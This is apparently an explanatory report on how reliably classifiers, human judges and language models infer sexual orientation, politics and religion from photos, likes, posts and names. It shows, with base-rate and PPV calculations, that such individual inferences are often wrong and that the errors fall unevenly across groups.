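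If that is correct, the published figures can't be reproduced from the shared data, and the gap is too large to come from rounding. But Gelman writes that he has not run the code or examined the raw data. The authors had removed some variables, reordered others and added random noise to protect the people in the photographs, and they warned that this might change the results slightly. Mistakenly attaching the wrong labels to the faces would also push the AUC towards 0.5, and that could have happened in the original study, in the version the authors shared or in the reanalysis.

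The two replications don't depend on the disputed data, so there is still good evidence that dating photographs carry some information about sexual orientation. There is much less reason to rely on the specific figures of 0.81 or 0.91. For one photograph of a man, a reasonable range of AUCs is about 0.66 to 0.81, which means a sensitivity and specificity of roughly 62 to 73 percent. These figures come from dating-site users who were white, or mostly white and Asian, and who chose their own photographs, so they may not hold for other people.

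### Political views from faces

*Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) applied a similar method to politics. The study used one profile picture from each of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, who had reported their own politics on a dating website or on Facebook. The classifier correctly told the conservative from the liberal in 72 percent of pairs of American dating-site users and 73 percent of pairs of American Facebook users. People are right about 55 percent of the time on the same task.

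An AUC of 0.72 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 66 percent each. Conservatives and liberals are both common, so a low base rate is less of a problem here than it is for sexual orientation. If half of a group were conservative and half liberal, about 66 percent of the people flagged as conservative would be conservative.

On the dating website, 27 percent of users called themselves conservative or very conservative and 23 percent called themselves liberal or very liberal. The rest said they were centrists, chose another label or didn't know, and Kosinski left them out. An employer who uploads an employee's photograph can't first exclude everyone who is neither conservative nor liberal. Suppose the classifier flagged half of those people as conservative. Out of 1,000 users, it would flag about 178 conservatives, 78 liberals and 250 people who were neither. Only 35 percent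 of the people it flagged would be conservative.

The Facebook sample was more selective still. Kosinski counted people as conservative only if they described themselves as conservative or Republican, agreed that they tended to vote for conservative candidates and disagreed that they tended to vote for liberal ones. That leaves out people with mixed views, who are presumably the hardest to classify. On the other hand, Kosinski argues that more precise labels might have made the classifier look more accurate, because labels such as "liberal" are crude. Someone who counts as liberal in Mississippi might feel conservative in Massachusetts. Both effects are plausible, and the study can't show which is larger.

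An employer already has some of the information that the classifier detects. Older people, white people and men are more likely to be conservative in the United States, and a photograph reveals age, ethnicity and sex. When Kosinski compared only people who matched on all three, the AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.68 for American dating-site users and from 0.73 to 0.71 for American Facebook users. An employer who has already chosen a base rate for, say, white men in their fifties should use the lower figure, because using the higher one would count age, ethnicity and sex twice.

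Kosinski compared the photographs with a 100-item personality questionnaire that the Facebook users had also filled in. The questionnaire predicted a person's politics with an AUC of 0.66, which was worse than the result from a single picture. This is striking evidence of how much can be inferred from a profile picture, but it is weaker support for a judgement about an employee, because a classifier can beat a questionnaire and still be wrong about a third of the people in a sample without centrists.

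Kosinski worries that even crude predictions could have large effects across a population, for example in targeting political messages, and that more or better photographs would probably raise the accuracy. He doesn't claim that the results are precise enough to settle an individual case.

### What people can tell from faces and voices

Parents and employers also rely on their own impressions, and psychologists have been testing such impressions for longer than they have been testing software. In most of these experiments, volunteers look at photographs of people who have stated their orientation and guess whether each one is gay or straight. They are usually right about 60 percent of the time, slightly better than chance. The Society Pages, a sociology website, quotes researchers who say they have found this effect in more than a dozen of their own experiments.

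People seem to need little time, and only part of the picture, to judge sexual orientation from a face better than chance. WIA Report's *Study Finds College Students Are Adept at Distinguishing Sexual Orientation* (2012) describes a 2012 experiment by Joshua Tabak and Vivian Zayas in which students saw each face for less than a second. The researchers used cropped greyscale photographs of people without glasses, make-up, piercings or facial hair. Leuner reviews an earlier experiment, by Nicholas Rule and Nalini Ambady in 2007, in which people beat chance after a twentieth of a second and a longer look made no significant difference.

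The word "adept" in WIA Report's headline is generous. If 4 percent of people are gay, and a judgement is right about 60 percent of gay and straight faces alike, only about 6 percent of the people judged gay would be gay. The best result that Leuner cites from Ambady's work is 70 percent, for silent ten-second video clips, which would raise that share to about 9 percent.

Some researchers doubt that faces reveal even this much. William Cox, the psychologist whose pink-shirt example appeared earlier, and his colleagues found that people could not judge orientation from dating-profile photographs better than chance. *Evidence for the absence of stimulus quality differences*, a reply to their work, defends the earlier experiments and counts roughly 22 articles since 2007 that report better-than-chance judgements from faces or parts of faces. A requester does not need to settle whether the effect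 exists, because the answer for one person is nearly the same whether the true accuracy is 50 or 60 percent.

Most of these studies sort people into two categories. Bjornsdottir and colleagues (2021) instead asked people to judge how attracted someone was to women and to men, and found that the judgements correlated with the person's own reports. This finding is closer to a claim about attraction than about identity. A correlation across many faces can be real even when judgements of individual faces are unreliable.

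The evidence for voices is more mixed. *Gender (Conformity) Matters* (2019) summarises earlier research as showing that people can detect sexual orientation with above-chance accuracy from faces and only "sometimes" from voices. The study's own comparison used photographs and recordings of 18 people in each of four groups: lesbian women, straight women, gay men and straight men. With so few speakers, one man whose voice fits the stereotype changes his group's results by more than five percentage points. "Above chance" means only that a result is unlikely to be due to luck. An accuracy of 52 percent would qualify if there were enough judgements, so a requester can't use the phrase as a figure in the base-rate calculation.

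People also label far too many others gay. Leuner describes 2010 research by Christopher Olivola and Alexander Todorov in which people estimated that 90 percent of the population was heterosexual, but answered "heterosexual" only 60 percent of the time when judging photographs. They therefore called 40 percent of the people in the photographs gay. If only 10 percent were gay, in line with the judges' estimate for the population, at most a quarter of those "gay" answers could have been right, even if the judges had recognised every gay person.

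## Reading accuracy figures from likes, posts and names

People also leave clues to their sexual orientation or beliefs in their online friendships, likes, posts and names. Studies of these clues report their results in several measures, few of which give the chance that a positive answer is right.

### Friends and likes

In 2009 Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, two MIT students, published *Gaydar*, a class project that predicted men's sexual orientation from their Facebook friends. They analysed 4,080 profiles from the MIT network. Gay men had around seven times as many gay friends as straight men did, according to FlowingData, a statistics blog.

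Discover's *Computer Program Can "Out" Gay Facebook Users* describes a program trained on the friend lists of 1,544 self-described straight men, 33 gay men and 21 bisexual men. Labeling every man straight would have been correct for 97 percent of them. With only 33 gay men, classifying one more of them correctly changes the measured sensitivity by three percentage points.

Marcus (2009) reports in *'Too much information'* that the students then tried the program on men they privately knew to be gay, and it flagged every one. This tests only sensitivity, because a program that flagged every man at MIT would also have passed. The students could not verify all of the predictions, as ABC News' *'Gaydar' on Facebook* notes, so the check gives no false positive rate. Such a program might wrongly flag a straight man with a gay brother and a gay flatmate.

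Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, predicted personal traits from Facebook likes. They studied 58,466 American volunteers, who had an average of 170 likes each, and took information about their traits from Facebook profiles and an online survey. The model distinguished gay men from straight men in 88 percent of cases, Democrats from Republicans in 85 percent, and Christians from Muslims in 82 percent.

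These percentages are AUCs, the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly. A headline on Towleroad, a gay news site, soon misreported the first one as correctly predicting "if You're Gay 88 Percent of the Time". Under the bell-curve assumption used for faces, an AUC of 0.88 means a sensitivity and specificity of about 80 percent each. In a group of 1,000 men of whom 40 are gay, the model would flag 32 gay men and about 192 straight men, so 14 percent of its flags would be correct.

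Each comparison also involved only two groups. An AUC of 0.82 for Christians and Muslims corresponds to an error rate of about 26 percent in each group. Among 1,000 people in England and Wales, about 65 are Muslim and 462 are Christian. The model would label 48 of the Muslims and 120 of the Christians as Muslim, so only 29 percent of those labels would be right. The comparison doesn't show how the model would label the other 473 people, most of whom have no religion.

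### Posts, and what an F1 score means

Inferring traits from likes required a model trained on a large data set, but a requester can now paste someone's posts into a chatbot. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two language models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model a person's writing and asked whether the writer was closer to the Republican or the Democratic Party. They did not train either model for the task, though Llama's instructions included two labelled examples to show the answer format.

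Some of the writing came from Debate.org, where 1,776 users had declared themselves Republicans and 1,735 Democrats. The rest came from 993 Reddit users labelled Republican and 999 labelled Democrat. Each text combined either everything a user wrote in one Debate.org debate or all of a user's sampled comments in one Reddit forum.

Lee and colleagues report *F1 scores*. For one label, F1 combines the PPV and the sensitivity:

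F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

The F1 score is an average of precision and recall that stays close to the lower of the two. *Macro F1* is the ordinary average of the F1 scores for all the labels, here Republican and Democrat. Guessing at random between two equally common labels gives a macro F1 of about 0.5.

An F1 score combines sensitivity and PPV, so different pairs of values can produce the same score. An F1 of 0.60 for one label could mean that both are 60 percent, or that the model finds everyone with the trait but is right about only 43 percent of the people it flags. Because PPV depends on the base rate, F1 does too. A classifier with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity has an F1 of 0.90 for a trait that half of the people have. If only 4 percent have it, the PPV is 27 percent and the F1 falls to 0.42.

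But in a balanced two-way test where both kinds of error are about equally common, macro F1, accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are nearly the same. So a macro F1 of 0.80 from Lee and colleagues can be read as roughly 80 percent of users classified correctly.

| What the model judged | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| One text, GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.62 |
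| One user's non-political texts, GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| One user's political texts, GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The scores for whole users are higher because they combine the model's answers for many texts. From a single text, GPT-4o would be wrong about the writer more than a third of the time.

The 0.80 for non-political Reddit texts is the most striking result but the least reliable. The paper's supplement gives 0.69 for the same measure when the researchers split the data into five parts and tested each separately. If they split it by text, each part would have held fewer texts per user, which could explain the lower score.

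"Non-political" is also a loose description. GPT-4o sorted the forums by topic from their descriptions, and it put MarchAgainstNazis, FOXNEWS and climateskeptics outside politics. When Lee and colleagues used another classifier to remove texts that looked political, the score for non-political Reddit texts was 0.72, in a test on half the users. They take this as a sign that the result is robust. The score is still well above chance, but for someone who rarely writes about politics, 72 percent is a more cautious estimate than 80.

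### Who was in the sample

Lee and colleagues labeled Reddit users' politics by forum, without asking the users themselves. They chose people who had commented in r/Conservative or r/democrats, two partisan forums, and whose comments there had earned more approval than disapproval on average. They removed those comments before testing the models. To check the labels, five of the authors read 50 comments from the two forums and guessed each writer's side. They were right 85 percent of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 92 percent of the time. This shows that the comments sounded partisan to readers, which is weaker evidence of the users' politics than their own statements would be.

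The users are therefore clear partisans, whose other posts probably reveal more than most people's. The Debate.org sample is selective too, as the study included only 8 percent of the 42,906 debaters in the full data set. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that both samples favour people unusually willing to show their politics.

The models also had to label everyone a Democrat or a Republican, even though about 45 percent of American adults call themselves independents. Suppose a model labels 80 percent of partisans correctly and labels half of independents Republican. Among 1,000 adults, with the party shares given earlier, it would label 216 Republicans, 54 Democrats and 225 independents as Republican, so 44 percent of the people with that label would call themselves Republicans. If the claim is instead that an employee leans Republican, more of those labels would be correct, because many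 independents lean towards a party.

### Confidence from 1 to 5

Both models rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and accuracy rose with the rating on both websites. GPT-4o's F1 was around 0.5, no better than guessing, at its lowest rating and above 0.8 at its highest. The ratings therefore helped separate informative texts from uninformative ones, but they are not probabilities.

High ratings were associated with politically charged words, both openly political ones such as "abortion" and "tax" and cultural ones such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". Topic also mattered on Debate.org, where GPT-4o scored 0.74 from a user's arguments about religion, close to its score for politics, but much lower from arguments about sports, music, fashion and films.

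Most Reddit texts got low ratings. The best-performing method used only the texts with each user's highest rating, an average of 2.4 out of 21 non-political texts per user. If an employer pastes in a few posts about football, it might be that none would get a high rating, and the score of 0.8 would not apply to those posts.

### Names, and accuracy across several labels

Accuracy is harder to interpret when there are more than two possible answers. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) gave language models people's names and locations and asked for their ethnicity, caste or religious sect. For Lebanon, where voter records include sect, he sampled 500 people from each of seven sects. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of the six models, got 64.3 percent correct, and GPT-4o got 54.5 percent. Guessing at random would get about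 14 percent.

The overall figure averages very different results:

| Sect | Share of its members that Gemini labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Armenian Orthodox | 97.4% |
| Shia | 86.4% |
| Maronite | 77.0% |
| Sunni | 76.8% |
| Druze | 55.2% |
| Roman Orthodox | 45.2% |
| Roman Catholic | 12.2% |

Dasanaike calls these figures accuracy by sect, but each one is a sensitivity, the share of a sect's members who were labeled correctly. A requester who sees the label "Maronite" needs to know what share of the people given that label are Maronite. Dasanaike does not report that share.

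That share depends on how many people from other groups the model gives the same label. Gemini labelled 385 of the 500 Maronites correctly and mislabelled 439 of the 500 Roman Catholics. Dasanaike suggests that the names of some Christian sects overlap. If 300 of those Roman Catholics had been labelled Maronite, at most 56 percent of the "Maronite" labels would have been right, even though the sensitivity for Maronites was 77 percent.

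For any one label, write *p* for the share of the population in that group and *s* for its sensitivity. For each other group *j*, write *pⱼ* for its share of the population and *eⱼ* for the share of its members who wrongly get the label. Then:

PPV = *ps* / (*ps* + the sum of *pⱼeⱼ* over all the other groups)

To find the *eⱼ*, a reader needs a *confusion matrix*, a table that shows how many members of each group received each label. Many matrices give the same overall accuracy of 64.3 percent, so a reader can't calculate the PPV for one sect from that figure.

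Equal samples also hide the effect of group size. Suppose Gemini wrongly labeled 1 percent of people from the other six sects "Armenian Orthodox." In Dasanaike's sample, 487 of the "Armenian Orthodox" labels would be right and 30 wrong, a PPV of 94 percent. In a population where only 2 percent were Armenian Orthodox, the PPV would drop to about 67 percent with the same error rates.

Dasanaike's American results show how much the sample can affect overall accuracy. Gemini correctly identified the race of 83.8 percent of Florida voters in a sample with equal numbers from four racial groups. It was correct for 90.4 percent of people in a sample of local officials, about 65 percent of whom were white. Dasanaike attributes the higher figure to the make-up of the sample, because white people's names are generally easier to classify.

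Dasanaike also compared totals for whole countries. In India, Gemini labelled 80.2 percent of a sample of voters Hindu and 13.9 percent Muslim, close to the census figures of 79.8 and 14.2 percent. But totals can match even when individual labels are wrong, because a Hindu labelled Muslim cancels out a Muslim labelled Hindu. Dasanaike says these comparisons cannot measure accuracy for individuals.

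Even perfect accuracy on the Lebanese records would show only a person's registered sect, not what they believe. A name usually reflects the family that chose it, so a parent can't use it to learn whether a daughter has left the family's religion.

### Photos, videos and the answer "unknown"

Vision-language models are chatbots that can also interpret images. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, tested several of them on 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had posted online. The models had to infer each person's gender, age, education, marital status, income, location and occupation. The study did not test inferences about sexual orientation, religion or politics.

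The researchers told the models to answer "unknown" when a video gave too little evidence, and the models often did. For marital status, they answered "unknown" for 56 to 99 percent of videos, depending on the model and on whether it saw the whole video or still frames. The accuracy figures leave out these "unknown" answers. One version of Alibaba's Qwen model was right about marital status 88 percent of the time when it answered, but it answered for only about one video in ten, so it was right for 9 percent of all the videos. Human judges answered every time and were right about 48 percent of the time.

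The models that Zhang and colleagues describe as superhuman outscored human judges partly by skipping hard cases. The judges could also skip cases but did so only for location, where they answered "unknown" about a third of the time. The paper also reports some of its highest scores inconsistently. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at judging occupation from single frames is 77 percent in the text but 45 percent in the table.

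A system that answers "unknown" for most people may produce fewer false positives than one that must always choose, so a high rate of "unknown" isn't a defect. But a requester needs to know how often the system declines to answer and how often, when it does answer, it assigns the trait to people who don't have it.

*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 50 models on a different task, connecting pieces of information about the same person, for example by matching a face to a name and then to an address. The researchers invented 40 people and created ten images and a written description for each. The paper reports that 60 percent of widely used models could make such connections, with accuracy of up to 80 percent.

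Linking of this kind could help someone build a profile of an employee from scattered documents, but it is different from guessing a trait that none of the documents contains. Because the aim is to measure how much private information a model can expose, the scoring counts both refusals and wrong answers as failures. A model that refuses can therefore score the same as one that harms a bystander by naming the wrong person.

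Neither benchmark reports false positives for sexual orientation, religion or politics at a realistic base rate. Zhang and colleagues did not test those traits, and their 40 people were invented, so they have no real base rate. Lee and colleagues tested politics in balanced samples, and Dasanaike tested sect with equal numbers from each group.

### Common opinions and rare beliefs

The missing false positives matter much more for some claims than for others. The table uses the base rates given earlier for each group and a hypothetical classifier with 80 percent sensitivity and specificity, about what GPT-4o's best score on non-political Reddit texts implies.

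| Claim | Base rate | Share of positive answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Supports one of two equally popular parties | 50% | 80% |
| Is Christian (England and Wales) | 46.2% | 77% |
| Has no religious affiliation (US adults) | 29% | 62% |
| Has a different affiliation from an evangelical or Catholic parent (US teenagers) | about 20% | 50% |
| Is Muslim (England and Wales) | 6.5% | 22% |
| Is an atheist (US adults) | 5% | 17% |
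| Is Jewish (England and Wales) | 0.5% | 2% |

The base-rate problem largely disappears for the two parties, but one answer in five is still wrong. An employer who acted on the answers for 50 employees would misjudge about ten of them. The base-rate problem returns if one party is much less common in the workforce. In an office where one person in ten is a Republican, only 31 percent of the people labelled Republican would be Republicans.

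The base rate problem returns in full when a belief is rare. Most people labelled Muslim, atheist or Jewish would be labelled wrongly, and a better classifier would help only if it produced far fewer false positives among people who don't hold the belief. For half of the "Jewish" labels to be right at 80 percent sensitivity, the false positive rate would have to fall from 20 percent to 0.4 percent.

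### What to look for in a paper

A requester needs four things before using an accuracy figure from any study of this kind:

- The share of the test set that has the trait. If it differs from the share in the person's own group, the paper's PPV, F1 and accuracy won't carry over.
- The source of the labels, such as a survey answer, a profile, a forum or an official register. The label has to match the claim, because "comments in r/Conservative" and "votes Republican" are different things.
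- The people left out. They may be bisexual people, independents, followers of other religions, or everyone for whom the model answered "unknown". The person in question may be one of them.
- Sensitivity and specificity at one stated threshold, with the number of people behind each. For a balanced two-way test, accuracy or macro F1 is a fair substitute if both kinds of error are about equally common. For a test with several labels, only the confusion matrix will do.

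## Checking whether the error rates apply to this person

Sensitivity and specificity are averages over the people a study tested, so one person's chance of a false positive can differ from the reported rate. A classifier that flags 27 percent of straight men overall might flag 60 percent of one fifth of them and 19 percent of the rest. If sensitivity is 73 percent and the base rate is 4 percent in both groups, about 10 percent of all flags would be correct. Among men like those in the first group, about 5 percent would be correct, and among the others about 14 percent.

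### Differences between the sample and the person

Researchers have run these tests on few kinds of people. A systematic review, *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (2018), found only seven studies that inferred sexual orientation from online data. Six used data from one of three social networks, and the seventh used data from a dating website.

A cue such as glasses can lose its value outside the sample. In Leuner's dating photographs, 20 percent of gay women wore glasses, but only 4 percent of straight women did. This gives a likelihood ratio of 5, so wearing glasses raises the probability that a woman is gay from a base rate of 4 percent to 17 percent. But far more than 4 percent of straight women need glasses, and many presumably took them off for the photograph. If 36 percent of gay women and 30 percent of straight women wore glasses in staff identity photographs,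 the likelihood ratio would be 1.2, and glasses would raise the probability from 4 percent to less than 5 percent.

Age can have a similar effect. In Leuner's sample of 18- to 35-year-olds, 57 percent of the straight men and 44 percent of the gay men had facial hair. A classifier that learned to treat a smooth face as slight evidence of being gay would apply that rule to almost every 14-year-old boy.

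Wang and Kosinski tested only white people. In their author note, they say they tried to find a more diverse sample and that similar facial differences probably exist in other ethnic groups. If so, researchers could train a classifier for those groups too, but that wouldn't show the error rates of a classifier trained on white faces when it is used on Black or Asian men.

They also point out that leaving out bisexual people doesn't invalidate the comparison between gay and straight people. But it leaves bisexual people without an error rate, and in the CDC's survey of American high school students, they outnumbered gay and lesbian students by almost three to one. If a classifier flagged 73 percent of gay and lesbian students and half of bisexual students, then out of 1,000 students it would flag 29 who were gay or lesbian and 57 who were bisexual. If a flag is taken to mean "gay", all 57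 are false positives that aren't included in the published specificity.

### Face shape or presentation

Whether the error rates carry over to someone who is not out depends on what the classifier detects. A man's grooming, expression and choice of photograph vary with whether he wants people to know he is gay, but his face shape stays much the same.

Wang and Kosinski emphasised face shape. They found that gay men's faces tended to have narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men's, and linked this to hormone exposure before birth. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell proposed a simpler explanation. They suspected that the classifier had mostly learned how people present themselves.

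To test this, they asked 8,000 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance, habits and orientation. Straight women wore eyeshadow much more often than lesbians did. Men attracted only to women were 35 percent more likely than other men (75 percent among those under 31) to have a beard, goatee or moustache. They were also 29 percent more likely to work outdoors, which could explain why the average straight man's face in the original study looked darker.

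The survey also let them calculate how often such answers alone would identify the lesbian in a pair of one lesbian and one straight woman. An AUC measures success at this same task.

| Information used | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Which woman is taller | 51% |
| Whether each wears eyeshadow | 63% |
| Eyeshadow and six more questions about make-up, hair, glasses and outdoor work | 70% |
| Wang and Kosinski's classifier, one photograph | 71% |

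In the survey, 2 percent of the lesbians and 0.5 percent of the straight women were over six feet tall, so such height was about four times as common among lesbians. But the survey included far more straight women, so the women that tall included 16 straight women and only 5 lesbians.

The 70 percent figure shows that presentation could explain the classifier's result with women, but it doesn't prove that it did. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give no equivalent figure for men, for whom the classifier did better.

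They attribute the apparent differences in face shape to camera angle. A photograph taken from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and they suggest that straight men more often take selfies that way. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), a case study from a course on quantitative reasoning, adds that Wang and Kosinski built their composite faces from the people their model classified with the highest confidence, which exaggerates the differences. It argues that separating face shape from self-presentation would require direct three-dimensional measurements.

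Kosinski and Wang reply that their classifier was about as accurate on a separate set of Facebook photographs, so dating photographs don't seem to be unusually revealing. They had also removed the backgrounds, and the software that turned each face into numbers was built to recognise the same person across different pictures, which should make it less sensitive to temporary details. Predictions from the outline of the face alone were over 70 percent accurate for men and over 60 percent accurate for women.

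The Facebook test is weaker evidence than it seems. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that people choose their own Facebook pictures too. Gelman and colleagues note that the gay men in that test had said they were looking for a male partner and had liked at least two pages such as "I love being gay". These men were at least as open as those on the dating site. The software's output also reflects expression and pose. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, found that the output could separate smiling from neutral faces 92 percent of the time, and could pick out the faces turned to the right in all of 576 test images.

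Leuner tested several of these explanations, with mixed results:

- Facial hair and glasses explained little of the result for men. When Leuner balanced the sample so that half of the gay men and half of the straight men had facial hair, the AUC fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. Balancing glasses made about as little difference.
- No single angle of the head was strongly related to orientation. The largest correlation was 0.16. But Leuner had already discarded the photographs with the steepest angles, and did not test the angles in combination.
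- Face shape alone gave an AUC of 0.62 for men and 0.72 for women. But the outline of the face, one of the best features in the original study, was among the worst here.
- Colour alone did just as well. Leuner blurred each photograph into a grid of 25 coloured squares, which leaves no facial features to measure, and still got 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women.

The result from the blurred photographs is the hardest to explain by face shape alone. A difference in colour could come from make-up, lighting, the type of phone, each website's image compression or a real difference in skin brightness. Leuner leaves the cause open. Presentation and photography probably explain a good part of the classifier's accuracy, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it.

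Kosinski and Wang argue that the threat to privacy is much the same even if grooming explains everything, because people make many of these choices without thinking. That is fair for people who post such pictures, but the cause matters more for a parent with an ordinary family photograph. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe an early study based on social media in which people identified gay men with about 58 percent accuracy. Accuracy dropped to 52 percent with Facebook photographs that the men's friends had posted. The likelihood ratio of a "gay" judgement then falls from about 1.4 to 1.1, which makes the judgement close to worthless as evidence.

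### Signals meant for someone else

Gelman and colleagues suspect that many noticeable signs of being gay are deliberate. They describe "gaydar" as a form of communication that developed among gay people, who wanted to find one another without drawing other people's attention. An outsider may notice some of these signals, even though they were meant for other gay people.

Dating-site users are an extreme case because they want strangers to know whom they hope to meet. A gay son who hasn't come out to his parents may signal his orientation to friends but avoid doing so at home. The photographs his parents have could then show fewer signs than a dating profile would, and the classifier would be more likely to miss him.

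Lower sensitivity also makes a flag less reliable, unless the false positive rate falls too. With 73 percent sensitivity and a 27 percent false positive rate, a flag raises the probability that a teenager is gay from a base rate of 4 percent to 10 percent. If the classifier catches only 40 percent of gay teenagers who are not out, and still flags 27 percent of straight teenagers, a flag raises the probability to 6 percent. The 40 percent is hypothetical, and to measure the real figure, researchers would need to know the orientation of teenagers who are hiding it.

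### Who gets the false positives

Straight people can send the same signals without meaning to. Gelman and colleagues mention fashion-conscious "metrosexual" men and working-class women in the American Midwest as straight people who may be mistaken for gay. In their view, people can easily tell when someone doesn't fit gender stereotypes, but it is unclear how this relates to sexual orientation.

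A classifier that relies on facial femininity to identify gay men will concentrate its false positives on straight men with feminine faces. According to *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Wang and Kosinski trained a second network to tell men from women and used its estimate of how likely a face was to be female as a measure of femininity. By this measure, gay men's faces were more feminine on average than straight men's. Kosinski and Wang stress that this is only an average and that plenty of gay men are masculine. Some straight men also have feminine faces, and because straight men far outnumber gay men, many of the men with feminine faces will be straight.

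*At the Crossroads of Conspicuous and Concealable* (Johnson and Ghavami, 2011) provides direct evidence that human judges' false positive rates differ between groups. Johnson and Ghavami showed 300 dating-site photographs to 51 heterosexual students and 20 gay men and lesbians, who labelled each face gay or straight. The people pictured were Black, white or Asian men and women, with 25 gay and 25 straight people in each of the six groups. The last two columns below are calculated from their results, and the PPV assumes a 4 percent base rate in every group.

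| Group | Gay people judged gay | Straight people judged gay | Likelihood ratio | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 34% | 22% | 1.5 | 5.9% |
| White men | 43% | 31% | 1.4 | 5.4% |
| Asian men | 44% | 38% | 1.1 | 4.5% |
| Black women | 26% | 20% | 1.3 | 5.1% |
| White women | 34% | 25% | 1.4 | 5.4% |
| Asian women | 31% | 14% | 2.2 | 8.4% |

The false positive rate averages 25 percent across the six groups, but it is far higher for Asian men and far lower for Asian women. Judges called straight Asian men gay almost as often as they did gay Asian men, so their judgements were very weak evidence of whether an Asian man was gay.

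Johnson and Ghavami attribute this to stereotypes about gender. The judges rated Asian faces as more feminine and Black faces as more masculine, and they tended to read femininity in a man as a sign that he was gay. Under this theory, judges should also have called Black women lesbian more often, but they did not. The gay and lesbian judges showed the same pattern as the straight ones.

Each percentage is based on only 25 faces, so some of the differences may come from the particular photographs. Because the study tested people, its percentages also can't be used as a classifier's error rates. They do show that one overall false positive rate can hide a nearly threefold difference between groups, and a requester should ask for each group's rate before relying on an answer.

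### People who read about views they do not hold

Inferences about belief have a similar problem with people who are interested in a view they don't share. A historian of communism follows Marxist pages, a Christian student of Islam reads and quotes the Qur'an, and a comedian may post about a party only to mock it. The error rates for likes and posts in the previous section are averages over whole samples, so they don't show how often a classifier mistakes such people for believers.

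Average error rates are likely to overstate how much a flag reveals about this person. Suppose a classifier flags 80 percent of Muslims and 20 percent of non-Muslims overall, but 80 percent of non-Muslims who study Islam. For someone who studies Islam, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, so a flag doesn't change the probability from the base rate. An employer who applied the average rates would use a ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

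A chatbot that reads whole posts could do better than a model that uses only a list of likes, because it may recognise a quotation or a joke. A test would have to measure whether it does so reliably. An employee who supplies only a few sarcastic posts gives the chatbot little context.

### Adding the requester's suspicion

A parent who asks whether a son is gay usually suspects it already, and that suspicion can raise the probability above the base rate before the classifier is run. The size of the increase should depend on how much more often parents of gay sons suspect this than parents of straight sons do.

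Experiments with photographs give a rough idea of how weak an impression can be. People who are right about 60 percent of the time on a balanced set have a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Such an impression raises the probability from 3.2 percent, the low end of the range for an American high school student, to only about 4.7 percent.

Parents know their sons far better than a volunteer knows a face in a photograph, so their suspicions may be better evidence. But a suspicion would need a likelihood ratio of about 30 to raise the probability that a son is gay from 3.2 percent to 50 percent. For example, if 60 percent of parents of gay sons suspected it, no more than 2 percent of parents of straight sons could. A son's own statement might be evidence that strong, but then the parent wouldn't need a classifier.

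Combining suspicion with a flag is harder than multiplying two likelihood ratios, because both may rest on the same cues. The correct sum is:

odds after both = odds before × likelihood ratio of the suspicion × likelihood ratio of a flag *among people who already arouse that suspicion*

Suppose 45 percent of gay boys and 15 percent of straight boys have a feminine appearance, a likelihood ratio of 3. A parent notices that their son has this appearance and suspects he is gay. The appearance raises the probability from 3.2 to 9 percent. The parent then uploads his photograph to a classifier that detects only that appearance. It would flag every boy who has it, gay or straight, so the last factor in the calculation is 1 and the probability stays at 9 percent. A parent who multiplied the odds by 3 again would count the same evidence twice and get 23 percent.

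Real classifiers probably pick up some things a parent misses, so the right answer usually lies between these two figures. But parents who ask are more likely to have sons who don't fit gender stereotypes. A classifier is most likely to mistakenly flag straight boys like these, so the false positive rate for boys in general will be too low for them.

### More photographs and repeated questions

Five photographs of the same person appear to provide less than five times as much evidence as one. Under the bell-curve model from the section on faces, averaging the scores of *n* independent photographs multiplies the distance *d* between gay and straight men by √*n*. Five independent photographs would therefore raise an AUC of 0.81 to about 0.975, but Wang and Kosinski's classifier reached 0.91 with five photographs.

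The shortfall is what one would expect if the errors were correlated. A straight man whose face or style misleads the classifier in one photograph will often mislead it in the next. If the errors for two photographs of the same man have a correlation of ρ, the model gives:

*d* with *n* photographs = *d* with one × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

An increase in AUC from 0.81 to 0.91 implies that ρ is about 0.29 and that the five photographs carried as much information as about 2.3 independent ones. These figures are calculated from the model and are not findings of the study. The one check on them is that the model predicts an AUC of 0.89 for three photographs, and Leuner gives Wang and Kosinski's figure as 0.88. The model also implies that the AUC cannot exceed about 0.95, however many photographs of the same man the classifier uses.

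In Leuner's results, going from one photograph to three raised the AUC for men almost as much as it would have if the photographs were independent. However, only 393 men had three or more photographs, and they may differ from the rest. Leuner also describes dividing the photographs at random for training and testing, apparently without keeping each person's photographs together. If so, the classifier could have been trained on one photograph of a man and tested on another.

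Posts can overlap in the same way. Twenty comments written about one election in one week are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty.

Asking a chatbot the same question again adds no evidence about the person, because the photograph or posts are the same and any change in the answer comes from randomness in how the chatbot chooses its words. Repeating the question can show how stable the answer is, but a model that misreads a man's style may misread it every time. If the base rate is 3.2 percent and a flag has a likelihood ratio of 2.7, one flag raises the probability to about 8 percent. A parent who asked five times, got five flags and treated them as independent would calculate 83 percent, but the correct figure would still be about 8 percent.

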